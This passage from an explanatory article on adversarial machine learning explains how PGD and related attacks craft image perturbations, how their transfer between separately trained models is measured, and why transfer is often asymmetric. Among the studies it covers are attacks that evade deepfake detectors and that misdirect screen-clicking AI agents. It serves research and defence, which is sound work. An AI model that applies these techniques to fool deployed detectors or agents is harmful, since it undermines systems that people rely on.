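# Why PGD Adversarial Examples Transfer Between Separately Trained Models, and Why the Transfer Is Often Asymmetric

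## How PGD attacks work and how their transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too small for a person to notice. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way of finding the change. The attacker takes one model and alters the image's pixels in several small steps to raise that model's error. The resulting image often fools other models too, even ones that the attacker has never inspected and that other people trained on different data. Researchers call this transfer. It is often asymmetric, so images made to fool model A may fool model B most of the time, while images made to fool B rarely fool A. Some researchers attribute transfer to the models' gradients, which may point in similar directions.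 Others attribute it to fragile patterns in the training data that many models learn to use, or to similarities between the models' internal representations. Choosing between these explanations requires defining exactly how the attack works and what counts as a transfer.

### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has three numbers for each pixel and therefore 150,528 in all, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. To read the scores z₁, z₂ and so on as probabilities, one applies the softmax function:

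pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

The loss is a single number that measures how bad the model's answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right class. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the model's internal weights over many images to reduce the loss.

An attacker changes the image and leaves the model's weights fixed. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the input gradient, which has one entry for each number in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. An entry of 2 means that raising the number by 0.001 adds about 0.002 to the loss, and an entry of −2 means that lowering it by 0.001 does the same. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one pass.

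Without a limit on the change, an attacker could paint a dog over the cat. The limit is called the perturbation budget and is written ε (epsilon). Under the L-infinity norm, ε caps the change to each number separately. Under the L2 norm, it caps the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same ε therefore allows changes of very different sizes under the two norms. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives an L-infinity budget of 16/255 as common practice for transfer studies. This budget lets every number move by 16 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. If all 150,528 numbers move that far, the change has an L2 length of about 24.

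### The PGD update

Write xₜ for the image after t steps and gₜ for the input gradient at that image. PGD then repeats one of these two updates, depending on the norm:

L-infinity: xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + η · sign(gₜ) )

L2: xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + η · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₂ )

Here η (eta) is the step size and P is the projection back into the budget. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every number in the image moves by exactly η. To a first approximation, this step raises the loss as much as possible while changing each number by at most η. The L2 version divides the gradient by its length and takes a step of length η in that direction. The method is called "descent" by convention, although the attacker increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

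For L-infinity, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. For L2, it scales the total change down to length ε if it is longer than that. In both cases, a final clipping step keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image.

An illustration with two pixels shows the mechanics. Take a classifier with two classes and consider its margin m, the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. Suppose that

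m = −3x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.2

The model classifies the original image, (0.50, 0.50), correctly, with a margin m of 0.30. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and its gradient at this point is (1.28, −1.70). The attack has an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a step size of 0.04.

In step one, the signs of the gradient are +1 and −1, so the image moves to (0.54, 0.46). Both changes are within the budget, so the projection changes nothing. The margin has fallen to 0.02, but the model still classifies the image correctly.

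In the second step, the gradient is (1.49, −1.98), with the same signs as before, and the update moves the image to (0.58, 0.42). Each pixel is now 0.08 from its original value, so the projection moves the image back to (0.55, 0.45). The margin there is −0.05, so the classifier gets the image wrong.

Under the L2 norm, with the same budget and step size, the direction is (0.6, −0.8). The first step leads to (0.524, 0.468). The second would bring the total change to length 0.08, but the projection shrinks it to 0.05, giving (0.53, 0.46). The margin is still 0.05, so this attack fails. The L-infinity budget allowed a change of length 0.07, which was enough for that attack to succeed.

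Real attacks usually start from a random point within the budget instead of the original image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD the standard attack, tested the effect of the starting point on several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes). PGD was run from 100,000 random starts for each image. The final losses clustered tightly, but the final images were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between the changes were close to 90 degrees. Two runs of PGD on the same model therefore give two quite different examples that are about equally effective against that model, but PGD does not ensure that they are equally effective against another model.

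An attack that starts from the original image can reach the edge of the budget only if the step size times the number of steps is at least ε. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 or 20 steps of 2 with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, where brightness ran from 0 to 255. In both settings the product is larger than ε. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses 10 steps of 1.6/255 with ε = 16/255, so the product equals ε, and a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge only if the sign of its gradient never flips. The loss on the source model hardly rises after a modest number of steps.

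The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that the attacker wants any error. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong answer and steps down the loss for that answer instead of up the loss for the right one. Targeted attacks are harder, and the benchmark allows 300 steps for them. Getting targeted examples to transfer is harder still. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked five classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Untargeted examples transferred readily between the classifiers, but targeted examples made on a single model almost never led another model to predict the chosen label. Attacking several models at once made a large share of the targeted examples transfer.

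### The one-step ancestor and the automated descendants

PGD grew out of a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step of the full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is L-infinity PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image. The reasoning behind it treats the model as roughly linear. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average absolute value w, then moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εwn. For a fixed ε, this change grows with the number of inputs. For example, with 150,528 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.001 and an ε of 16/255, the score rises by more than 9.

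FGSM is exact for a linear classifier. On the two-pixel model above, it reaches (0.55, 0.45) in one step, while PGD took two. A deep network is nonlinear, so the gradient at the original image can give the wrong direction at the edge of the budget. In one comparison by Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 92.7% of clean images correctly. FGSM cut its accuracy to 27.5%, 7-step PGD to 1.2%, and 20-step PGD to 0.8%.

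Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the right class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so close to 0 that computer arithmetic rounds it to 0. They showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the gradient vanished and made PGD ineffective. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant made PGD effective without changing any of the model's answers.

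Croce and Hein's variant, Auto-PGD, begins with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. It also carries over part of each previous move as momentum. A second version replaces the cross-entropy with a loss based on the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores does not change it. Their test suite, AutoAttack, runs both versions along with FAB, another gradient attack, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from published defences, and for 13 of them accuracy under attack fell more than ten percentage points below the published figure. White-box success, the share of examples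 that fool the model they were made on, therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

### How researchers found transfer

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported both adversarial examples in deep networks and their transfer, before PGD or FGSM existed. The researchers used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They expected the result to depend on the chance details of one training run. To test this, they split the MNIST training images into two disjoint halves of 30,000 and trained a small network on each. Images made to fool the first network raised the second's error rate only from 2.1% to 5.9%. When they enlarged the same changes by more than half, to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%. Random noise of that size gave an error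 rate of only 2.7%, so the direction of the changes, not just their size, caused the errors.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found that models often make the same mistake. They attacked a deep network trained on MNIST and ran the resulting adversarial images through a much simpler linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier predicted the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, out of nine possible wrong digits. The researchers took this as a sign that the deep network behaved much like a linear one.

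Later work showed that transfer extends beyond neural networks and has practical uses. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) compared neural networks with logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, training five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of the examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between neural networks. Examples also transferred between different kinds of model, though unevenly. They then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, sending 800 queries to each, training a substitute model on the outputs, and using the substitute to make adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of these examples and Google's 88.94%.

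"Separately trained" models can differ a little or a lot. The most similar pairs differ only in the random numbers that set their initial weights. Mądry and colleagues used such pairs in their transfer tests because they expected transfer to be strongest there. Less similar pairs have different architectures, meaning different arrangements of layers. A similar architecture does not always mean stronger transfer. In ImageNet tests by Liu and colleagues, examples made on VGG-16 harmed ResNet-50 slightly more than examples made on ResNet-152 did. Training data can differ too, as with models trained on separate halves of MNIST. The least similar pairs perform different tasks, such as naming objects and judging something else about the picture, so an error on the target model has to be redefined.

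### Counting a transfer

The attacker uses the source model's gradients to make an adversarial example, then tries it on the target model. The simplest measure of transfer from source A to target B is transfer success, the share of examples made on A that fool B. A transfer table lists these shares for a set of models, with sources as rows and targets as columns, so the diagonal shows white-box success. Asymmetry is the difference between the A-to-B cell and the B-to-A cell.

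Published tables differ in what they report and how they are laid out, so a careless reader can get a result backwards. Liu and colleagues reported the target's remaining accuracy, so a cell of 19% means a transfer success rate of 81%. Mądry and colleagues also reported accuracy, and put the targets in the rows.

The choice of which images to count matters more. Every classifier gets some clean images wrong, and the attack didn't cause those errors, so a measure of transfer should exclude them. Suppose B misclassifies 200 of 1,000 clean images and 440 of the attacked ones, including the same 200. Its error rate under attack is 44%. But the attack caused errors on only 240 of the 800 images B first got right, so the transfer success rate is 30%. Including the clean errors makes an inaccurate model look vulnerable to every attack, which produces an asymmetry between accurate and inaccurate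 models that has nothing to do with transfer.

Comparing transfer in two directions requires the same budget both ways. The first transfer table, published by Szegedy and colleagues, included two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly the training penalised large weights. Examples made on the strongly penalised one gave the other an error rate of 87.1%, compared with 11.7% in the opposite direction. But the changes averaged 0.1 per pixel in the first direction and 0.062 in the second, because the experimenters had sought the smallest change that would work on each source. The strongly penalised classifier also erred on about 10% of its clean training images, so nearly all of the 11.7% may be ordinary mistakes.

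Liu and colleagues avoided clean errors by using 100 images that all five of their models classified correctly. This measures transfer in both directions on the same images, but it leaves out harder images, which probably have smaller margins and are easier to attack. The formal definition by Papernot and colleagues instead counts any change in the target's predicted label, even from a wrong label to the right one.

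### Relative transfer and the choice of denominator

Transfer success mixes two things: how well the attack on A suits B, and how easily B breaks under any attack. To separate them one can divide by the harm of an attack made directly on B. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, defined such a measure, which they call α₁, as part of a theory linking attack transfer to the reuse of trained models. For one input x it is

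α₁(A→B) = ℓ( B(x), B(x + δ_A) ) / ℓ( B(x), B(x + δ_B) )

Here δ_A and δ_B are the changes within the same budget that do the most harm to A and B respectively, and ℓ measures how far B's output moves from its output on the clean input. Because the measure doesn't use the true label, it also works when A and B have different tasks. The final value is the average of the ratios computed for each input.

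The order of those two operations affects the result. Suppose that on one input the transferred attack does 1 unit of harm and the direct attack does 10, and that on another input both do 1 unit. The average of the ratios is 0.55, while the ratio of the totals is 2/11, or 0.18. In theory α₁ lies between 0 and 1, because nothing within the budget can harm B more than δ_B. PGD finds δ_B only approximately, so a measured value can exceed 1.

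Where a paper reports only success rates, the nearest equivalent is the transfer success from A to B divided by the white-box success on B. The other common ratio is the share of examples fooling the source that also fool the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls this the fooling rate and describes it as the most popular metric in the field.

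The choice can reverse the asymmetry. In a hypothetical example, 40% of the examples made on A fool B, and 30% of those made on B fool A. White-box success is 60% on A and 100% on B, and every example that fools the target also fools its source.

| Direction | Transfer success | Divided by white-box success on the target | Divided by white-box success on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
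| B to A | 30% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

By plain transfer success, A is the better source by ten points. By relative transfer, B is better, because attacks from B succeed half as often on A as direct attacks do, while attacks from A succeed only two fifths as often on B as direct attacks do. The fooling rate favours A by a much wider gap than plain transfer success does. Plain transfer success suits an attacker who wants to know how many images will get through. Relative transfer is better suited to measuring how much two models' weaknesses overlap, because it corrects for one target being harder to fool than the other. The fooling rate corrects for failed attacks on the source, so it is useful for judging whether examples that worked once will work again, but it doesn't correct for differences in how hard the targets are to fool.

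The condition that every successful transfer also fooled its source can fail. On the two-pixel model above, the L2 attack ended at (0.53, 0.46) and failed. A second classifier, whose margin is −x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.4, has a margin of 0.10 at the original image and −0.01 at the attacked one, so the attack fails on its source and succeeds on its target. Transfer success counts such a case, but the fooling rate leaves it out. This seems to happen with real networks as well. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-50 itself 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6% of the time. Dividing the second rate by the first would give a "share" of 1.11.

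Relative transfer can also mislead, because its denominator depends on the strength of the white-box attack. If the target's gradients vanish in the way Croce and Hein described, PGD's white-box success will be low, and transferred attacks will look impressive by comparison. Suppose a better attack raised the white-box success on A in the illustration from 60% to 90%. Relative transfer from B to A would drop from 0.50 to 0.33 even though the transferred images were unchanged, and A would again be the better source.

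## What transfer tables show about direction

Transfer rates between two models often differ so much by direction that no choice of denominator removes the gap. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) published the first large table. They attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven architecture families and tested each one's examples on the other 17, giving 306 ordered pairs. Their main iterative attack, I-FGSM, starts at the original image and repeats the fast gradient sign step. They describe it as a form of PGD with an L-infinity budget.

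Examples made on VGG-16, a plain stack of convolutional layers from 2014, transferred very well to Inception-v2, a deeper network with parallel branches, but examples made on Inception-v2 did much worse against VGG-16. The two VGG networks were the best sources overall. Su and colleagues suggested that this is because later networks grew out of VGG's simple convolutional design, but they did not test the idea. Examples from most other models transferred well only within the same family. For instance, I-FGSM examples almost always transferred between ResNets of different depths.

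### Splitting a table into sources, targets and pairs

A stripe belongs to one model, whatever it is paired with, while high transfer within a family belongs to pairs of models. A simple sum keeps the two apart. Write T(A→B) for the transfer success from source A to target B:

T(A→B) = m + s_A + w_B + p_AB

Here m is the average of all the cells off the diagonal. The source strength s_A is how far A's examples beat that average across targets, and the target weakness w_B is how much more easily than average B falls to other models' examples. Both sum to zero over the models in the table. The pair effect p_AB is whatever remains. Writing the same equation for the opposite direction and subtracting gives the asymmetry:

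T(A→B) − T(B→A) = (s_A − w_A) − (s_B − w_B) + (p_AB − p_BA)

The gap between the two directions doesn't depend on the average transfer rate or on anything that helps both directions equally, so two ResNets can transfer to each other almost perfectly and show no asymmetry. A model that is a strong source and an equally weak target also adds nothing to the gap. The gap depends on each model's net strength, which is its source strength minus its target weakness. With N models, the least-squares estimate of a model's net strength is its row total minus its column total, divided by N, leaving out the diagonal.

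The following three-model table is an illustration, with transfer success in percent.

| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 46 | 44 | 90 |
| B | 18 | – | 38 | 56 |
| C | 12 | 22 | – | 34 |
| Column total | 30 | 68 | 82 | 180 |

The average cell is 30. Net strength is (90 − 30)/3 = 20 for A, (56 − 68)/3 = −4 for B and (34 − 82)/3 = −16 for C. The expected gap between A and B is therefore 24 points in A's favor. The actual gap is 46 − 18 = 28, so 4 points come from the pair effects. The expected gap between A and C is 36 and the actual gap is 32, while for B and C the expected gap is 12 and the actual gap is 16.

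Net strength does not distinguish between A being a good source and A being a hard target. Plain row averages are not a fair comparison because no model attacks itself, so A's row leaves out A, the hardest target in the table. For three models, the corrected source strength is (2 × row total + column total − grand total)/3, and target weakness is the same formula with row and column exchanged. A has a source strength of 10 and a target weakness of −10, so its advantage comes equally from both. C has a source strength of −10 and a target weakness of 6.

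The split adds percentage points, which works badly near 0 or 100 because rates cannot go past either end. When many cells are extreme, converting the rates to log-odds first works better. The split also shows where a gap is but not what causes it. Possible causes include the size of the target's input gradients, adversarial training of the source and the number of attack steps.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

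Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image, while vision transformers cut it into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. When transformers became competitive around 2020, researchers wanted to know whether attacks on one architecture would transfer to the other.

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, compared eight models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and seven on ImageNet. For each pair, they used 1,000 images that both models classified correctly. They ran FGSM, PGD and iterative FGSM with momentum, and reported the highest of the three transfer rates, so a given figure may not come from PGD. One pair was ViT-L-16, a 24-layer transformer, and BiT-M-R50, a convolutional network pretrained on a very large image collection.

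| Dataset | BiT-M-R50 to ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-16 to BiT-M-R50 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.5% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet | 11.8% | 34.3% |

The rates in the second column are roughly three to seven times those in the first, although Mahmood and colleagues presented both columns as evidence that little transfers between the two kinds of model. Relative transfer shows the same asymmetry, since on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet a direct PGD attack left neither model with more than 1.2% accuracy. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports the same direction for FGSM, with examples made on transformers raising other models' error rates more. It also reports good transfer between models of similar structure.

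The attack partly determines how poorly examples transfer. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) describes two changes to the attack for transformer sources. The modified attack ignores gradients that pass through the attention units and alters only some patches at each step. It greatly increased transfer in tests on eight transformers and seven convolutional networks, which suggests that the ordinary attacks had been fitting details of the source model.

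The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows that the divide persists. I-FGSM examples made on the convolutional ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and MobileNet-v2 33.6%, but the transformers ViT and Swin only 7.5% and 15.7%. These rates include the targets' ordinary errors, so the true transfer is somewhat lower. The benchmark can't show whether transfer is asymmetric, because ResNet-50 is its only source and it therefore gives just one row of a transfer table.

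### Sixty deepfake detectors

A gap between one transformer and one convolutional network could come from the architectures, the training or luck. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated some of these causes by building detectors, which label a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated, with every combination of backbone, pretraining and training data. They used six backbones (the main network beneath the final classifying layer), three convolutional and three transformers. They pretrained each backbone on either ImageNet or face recognition, then trained it on one of five sets of fakes: swapped faces, reenacted faces, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four. This gave 60 detectors and 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack.

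The attacks altered 2,000 manipulated images to make models classify them as authentic, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A success counted only if the target had recognised the unattacked image as a fake. The two attacks were a reduced version of AutoAttack, which still includes Auto-PGD, and CW-EOT; neither is plain PGD. CW-EOT optimises the margin instead of the cross-entropy and averages over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise, so the perturbation still works when the image moves slightly. Both attacks fooled their own source model more than 99% of the time on average. Averaged over all sources other than the target itself, AutoAttack transferred 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%.

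Mamede and colleagues measured the effect of sharing a backbone by fixing the pretraining and training data of both source and target, comparing pairs that shared a backbone with pairs that did not, and averaging the differences over all such groups. They measured the effects of the other traits in the same way, but left out pairs with the same backbone for architecture family, and detectors trained on all four kinds of fake for training data.

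| Trait that source and target share | Added transfer, AutoAttack | Added transfer, CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 points | 13.48 points |
| Pretraining | 9.39 points | 21.25 points |
| Training data | 3.19 points | 19.03 points |
| Architecture family | 3.73 points | 7.12 points |

All eight effects remained statistically significant after correction for the paper's 19 tests. Their ranking depends on the attack, with the backbone mattering most for AutoAttack, and pretraining and training data mattering most for CW-EOT. Any explanation of transfer has to account for both rankings. Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or internal representations, so the table ranks the similarities associated with transfer but does not identify the mechanism.

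In the terms of the split, these are symmetrical pair effects. A shared trait such as a backbone adds, on average, the same amount to transfer in both directions, so it doesn't contribute to an average asymmetry. The supplement tests direction separately by subtracting transfer one way from transfer the other way for every pair drawn from two groups. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Difference in transfer | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
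|---|---|---|
| Transformer to convolutional, minus the reverse | −2.30 (−4.48 to −0.11) | 0.89 (−7.32 to 9.10) |
| Face-recognition to ImageNet pretraining, minus the reverse | 0.94 (−2.06 to 3.94) | 5.96 (−1.25 to 13.17) |
| All fakes to a single kind, minus the reverse | 0.29 (−5.17 to 5.76) | 0.81 (−14.92 to 16.53) |

None of the six differences is significant after the correction. The first row is evidence against a general rule that transformers are better sources. The gap of 22 to 37 points between ViT-L-16 and BiT-M-R50 lies far outside both of that row's intervals, and the AutoAttack estimate has the opposite sign. Part of the contrast may come from low transfer, because rates that average 7% leave little room for a large gap. The last row is much weaker evidence, since its CW-EOT interval includes average differences of up to 15 points in either direction.

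Individual pairs can also be strongly asymmetric when the group average is near zero. If one transformer beats one convolutional network by 30 points and another loses by 30, the average is zero. The six tests therefore help show whether one group has greater net strength than another, but not how asymmetric a given pair is.

Mamede and colleagues then asked how exposed a target is to an attacker with many sources. They counted an image as vulnerable if any eligible source, under either attack, produced an example that fooled the target. Even when they excluded sources that had the target's backbone or had trained on all of its fakes, 64.48% of images were vulnerable on average. With CW-EOT alone the average was 62.59%, and with AutoAttack alone it was 29.71%. Each target still had 30 or 40 eligible sources, so the combined figure can be high even if no single source is strong. For example,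 ten sources that each fool a target on 10% of images, independently of one another, would together fool it on 65%. The 64.48% figure is an upper bound for an attacker without feedback from the target, who cannot tell which example will work. But it shows that a target's low column average can result from badly matched sources rather than robustness.

### Remote sensing and screen clicking

Two studies from August 2026 used PGD or its update rule and found large asymmetries within individual pairs of models. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked models that compare two overhead images of the same place and mark which land has changed and from what to what. They ran ordinary PGD on both images, with a random start, ten steps of 0.5/255 and a budget of 2/255. They measured harm as the percentage by which the attack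 lowered the model's F-score, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed and false detections. The table shows averages over four datasets, with source models as rows.

| Source | HRSCD4 | EGMSNet | BGSNet | CPGNet | ChangeMamba | FoBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 85.36 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| EGMSNet | 1.05 | 89.62 | 2.72 | 3.47 | 3.64 | 3.35 |
| BGSNet | 0.59 | 1.94 | 89.20 | 12.76 | 3.55 | 3.05 |
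| CPGNet | 0.87 | 3.42 | 26.59 | 89.59 | 7.29 | 6.18 |
| ChangeMamba | 0.76 | 2.92 | 4.72 | 5.82 | 89.69 | 10.34 |
| FoBa | 0.84 | 2.76 | 4.50 | 5.07 | 11.54 | 85.20 |

The off-diagonal average is only 4.43%. The largest value is 26.59%, from CPGNet to BGSNet, against 12.76% in the reverse direction. Both models use the same transformer encoder, the part that turns an image into features, which may well be why both numbers are high. The shared encoder cannot by itself explain why one number is about twice the other. A difference in how easily the two models break under direct attack cannot explain it either, because their white-box figures are almost equal.

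CPGNet has only a slight advantage against the other four models. It does 4.4% harm on average as a source and suffers 3.8% as a target, a lead of about 0.7 points. BGSNet does 2.3% and suffers 3.1%, a deficit of about 0.8. From these averages, CPGNet would be expected to lead BGSNet by 1.5 points, but it leads by 13.8, so about 12 points are specific to this pair. Most of the gap also comes from one dataset. On SECOND, a set of urban images, Yu and colleagues found 53.28% harm from CPGNet to BGSNet and 13.28% in the other direction, while the gaps on the other three datasets were 8.2, 4.4 and 2.7 points. CPGNet leads on all four, but without SECOND its average lead would be 5.1 points.

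The attacker's objective can also change the size of an asymmetry. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that read a screenshot and an instruction and return the coordinates to click. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click lands outside the correct element. The attacks used PGD's signed steps and projection, with a random start, 100 steps of 1/255 and a budget of 16/255, but replaced the usual loss with one of two objectives. One pushes the predicted click as far as possible from the correct point. The other, taken from earlier work, pushes the model's internal representation of the image away from its original value.

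| Objective | OS-Atlas to UGround | UGround to OS-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Displace the click | 17.01% | 38.56% |
| Change the representation | 14.16% | 54.72% |

UGround is the better source under both objectives, but the gap grows from about 22 points under the first to 41 under the second. Targeted attacks, which must land the click on a chosen element, seldom transferred, but they also transferred more often from UGround. The better of the two targeted objectives succeeded 3.37% of the time from OS-Atlas to UGround and 8.71% from UGround to OS-Atlas.

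White-box success does not predict these results. On UGround itself, the attack that displaces the click succeeded more often (72.93%) than the attack that changes the representation (42.21%), but its examples were less effective on OS-Atlas. The representation attack's examples fooled OS-Atlas more often than they fooled UGround, the model they were made on. Source strength, target weakness and pair effect can therefore all change with the attack, even when the models stay the same. With only two models, it is also impossible to tell whether UGround is a strong source or OS-Atlas is a weak target, because either would produce the same two numbers.

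### How a false asymmetry arises

Counting the target model's errors on clean images as transfers can by itself create a large gap between the two directions. Su and colleagues left out images that the source misclassified but kept those that only the target got wrong. Their most accurate model, NASNet, scored 82.7%, and their least accurate, the smallest MobileNet, scored 41.5%. MobileNet therefore misclassifies at least about half of the images that NASNet gets right, and these would count as transfers from NASNet to MobileNet before any attack. The rate from MobileNet to NASNet before any attack could be close to zero.

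The same arithmetic supports the result for VGG-16 and Inception-v2. VGG-16 is less accurate (71.5% against 73.9%), so its clean errors inflate transfer from Inception-v2 to VGG-16 by a few points. Observed transfer is still higher from VGG-16 to Inception-v2, so correcting for accuracy would widen the asymmetry slightly.

Mahmood and colleagues avoid the problem by using shared images. The deepfake and screen-clicking studies count all the images that the target gets right, which removes the clean errors but leaves each direction with a different set. In the screen-clicking study, Ran and Zhao had 1,071 usable tasks for OS-Atlas and 1,123 for UGround, out of 1,272. Transfer to OS-Atlas succeeded on 413 tasks and transfer to UGround on 191. The asymmetry remains even if the 413 include all 149 tasks that UGround got wrong on the clean screenshot. That would leave 264 successes on tasks that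 both models got right, compared with at most 191 in the other direction.

Differences in input size are harder to correct. Suppose an attack raises one pixel's brightness by 16 steps and lowers its neighbour's by 16. If the target model takes smaller images and the software averages the two pixels into one, the changes cancel. Enlarging an image by copying pixels preserves the changes. Attacks would then seem to transfer well from models with small inputs to models with large ones and badly in reverse, even if the two models had identical weaknesses.

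Su and colleagues found that resizing sharply reduced transfer, so they cropped the centre of the image when the target's input was smaller and added a white border when it was larger. This protects the pixel changes, but images are cropped in one direction and bordered in the other, and either operation can cause errors of its own. A fair test passes the clean images through the same operation and keeps only those that the target still classifies correctly. The problem persists on a smaller scale in recent work. Five of the 60 deepfake detectors took images of 256 by 256 pixels and the others 224 by 224, so 550 of the 3,540 ordered pairs cross between sizes. Other processing can reduce transfer as much: a light blur cut Ran and Zhao's direct success on OS-Atlas from 75.07% to 20.92%. A model whose software blurs or compresses its inputs will look like a hard target for reasons unrelated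 to its weights.

With a small sample, transfer rates in the two directions can differ by chance. If each direction is tested on 100 images and the rates are 40% and 30%, the 10-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. With 1,000 images per direction, the margin falls to about 4 points. When both directions use the same images, a more precise comparison uses only the images where one direction succeeds and the other fails.

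Testing more images does not make up for testing too few models. In the deepfake study, CW-EOT examples transferred from detectors pretrained on face recognition to detectors pretrained on ImageNet 12% of the time, and 6% of the time in the other direction. The comparison covers 900 pairs but only 60 detectors, each of which appears in 30 pairs, so one unusual detector affects 30 results. Mamede and colleagues allowed for this by removing one detector at a time and recalculating, and the resulting interval for the difference includes zero.

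Picking the pair with the largest gap from a table adds a further bias, because the largest of many gaps is likely to be partly due to chance. The six remote sensing models form 15 pairs, and the 13.8-point gap is the largest among them. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, so the effect of a detector's design can't be separated from chance variation between training runs. Training two copies of each model from different random weights would show how large a gap chance alone can produce. A gap between two different models should exceed that before anyone looks for a cause.

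## The view that input gradients explain transfer and its asymmetry

The most precise explanation proposed for a difference between the two directions of transfer that is too large to be chance is based on the models' input gradients. Before running either attack, one can use the two models' gradients at an image to estimate how much an example made on A will harm B, and how much one made on B will harm A.

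The idea goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that networks behave almost linearly. The input gradient of a linear classifier's score is its weight vector, which is the same for every image. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), they attributed transfer to the adversarial change being closely aligned with the model's weights. A second model that learned similar weights from the same task will then respond to the same change.

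Two models' weights don't have to be very similar for an attack to transfer. In the earlier example of a linear score with 150,528 inputs, FGSM moved the score by more than 9. Suppose the weights of this model and a second one all have the same absolute size, but have the same sign on only 55% of the inputs. In the second model, the effects of the 45% with opposite signs cancel the effects of an equal number with matching signs. The remaining 10% still move the second model's score by about 0.9.

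### The first-order formula

Near a given image, even a deep network is roughly linear. Let g_A and g_B be the input gradients of the two models' losses at image x. For a small change δ,

loss of B at (x + δ) ≈ loss of B at x + δ · g_B

The dot product δ · g_B multiplies each entry of the change by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the results. Under the L2 norm, the best attack on A in this approximation spends the whole budget along A's gradient, so δ = ε · g_A / ‖g_A‖₂. Substituting this gives

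rise in B's loss ≈ ε · (g_A · g_B) / ‖g_A‖₂ = ε · ‖g_B‖₂ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. The gradient alignment, cos θ, is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) and tested it on a range of classifiers.

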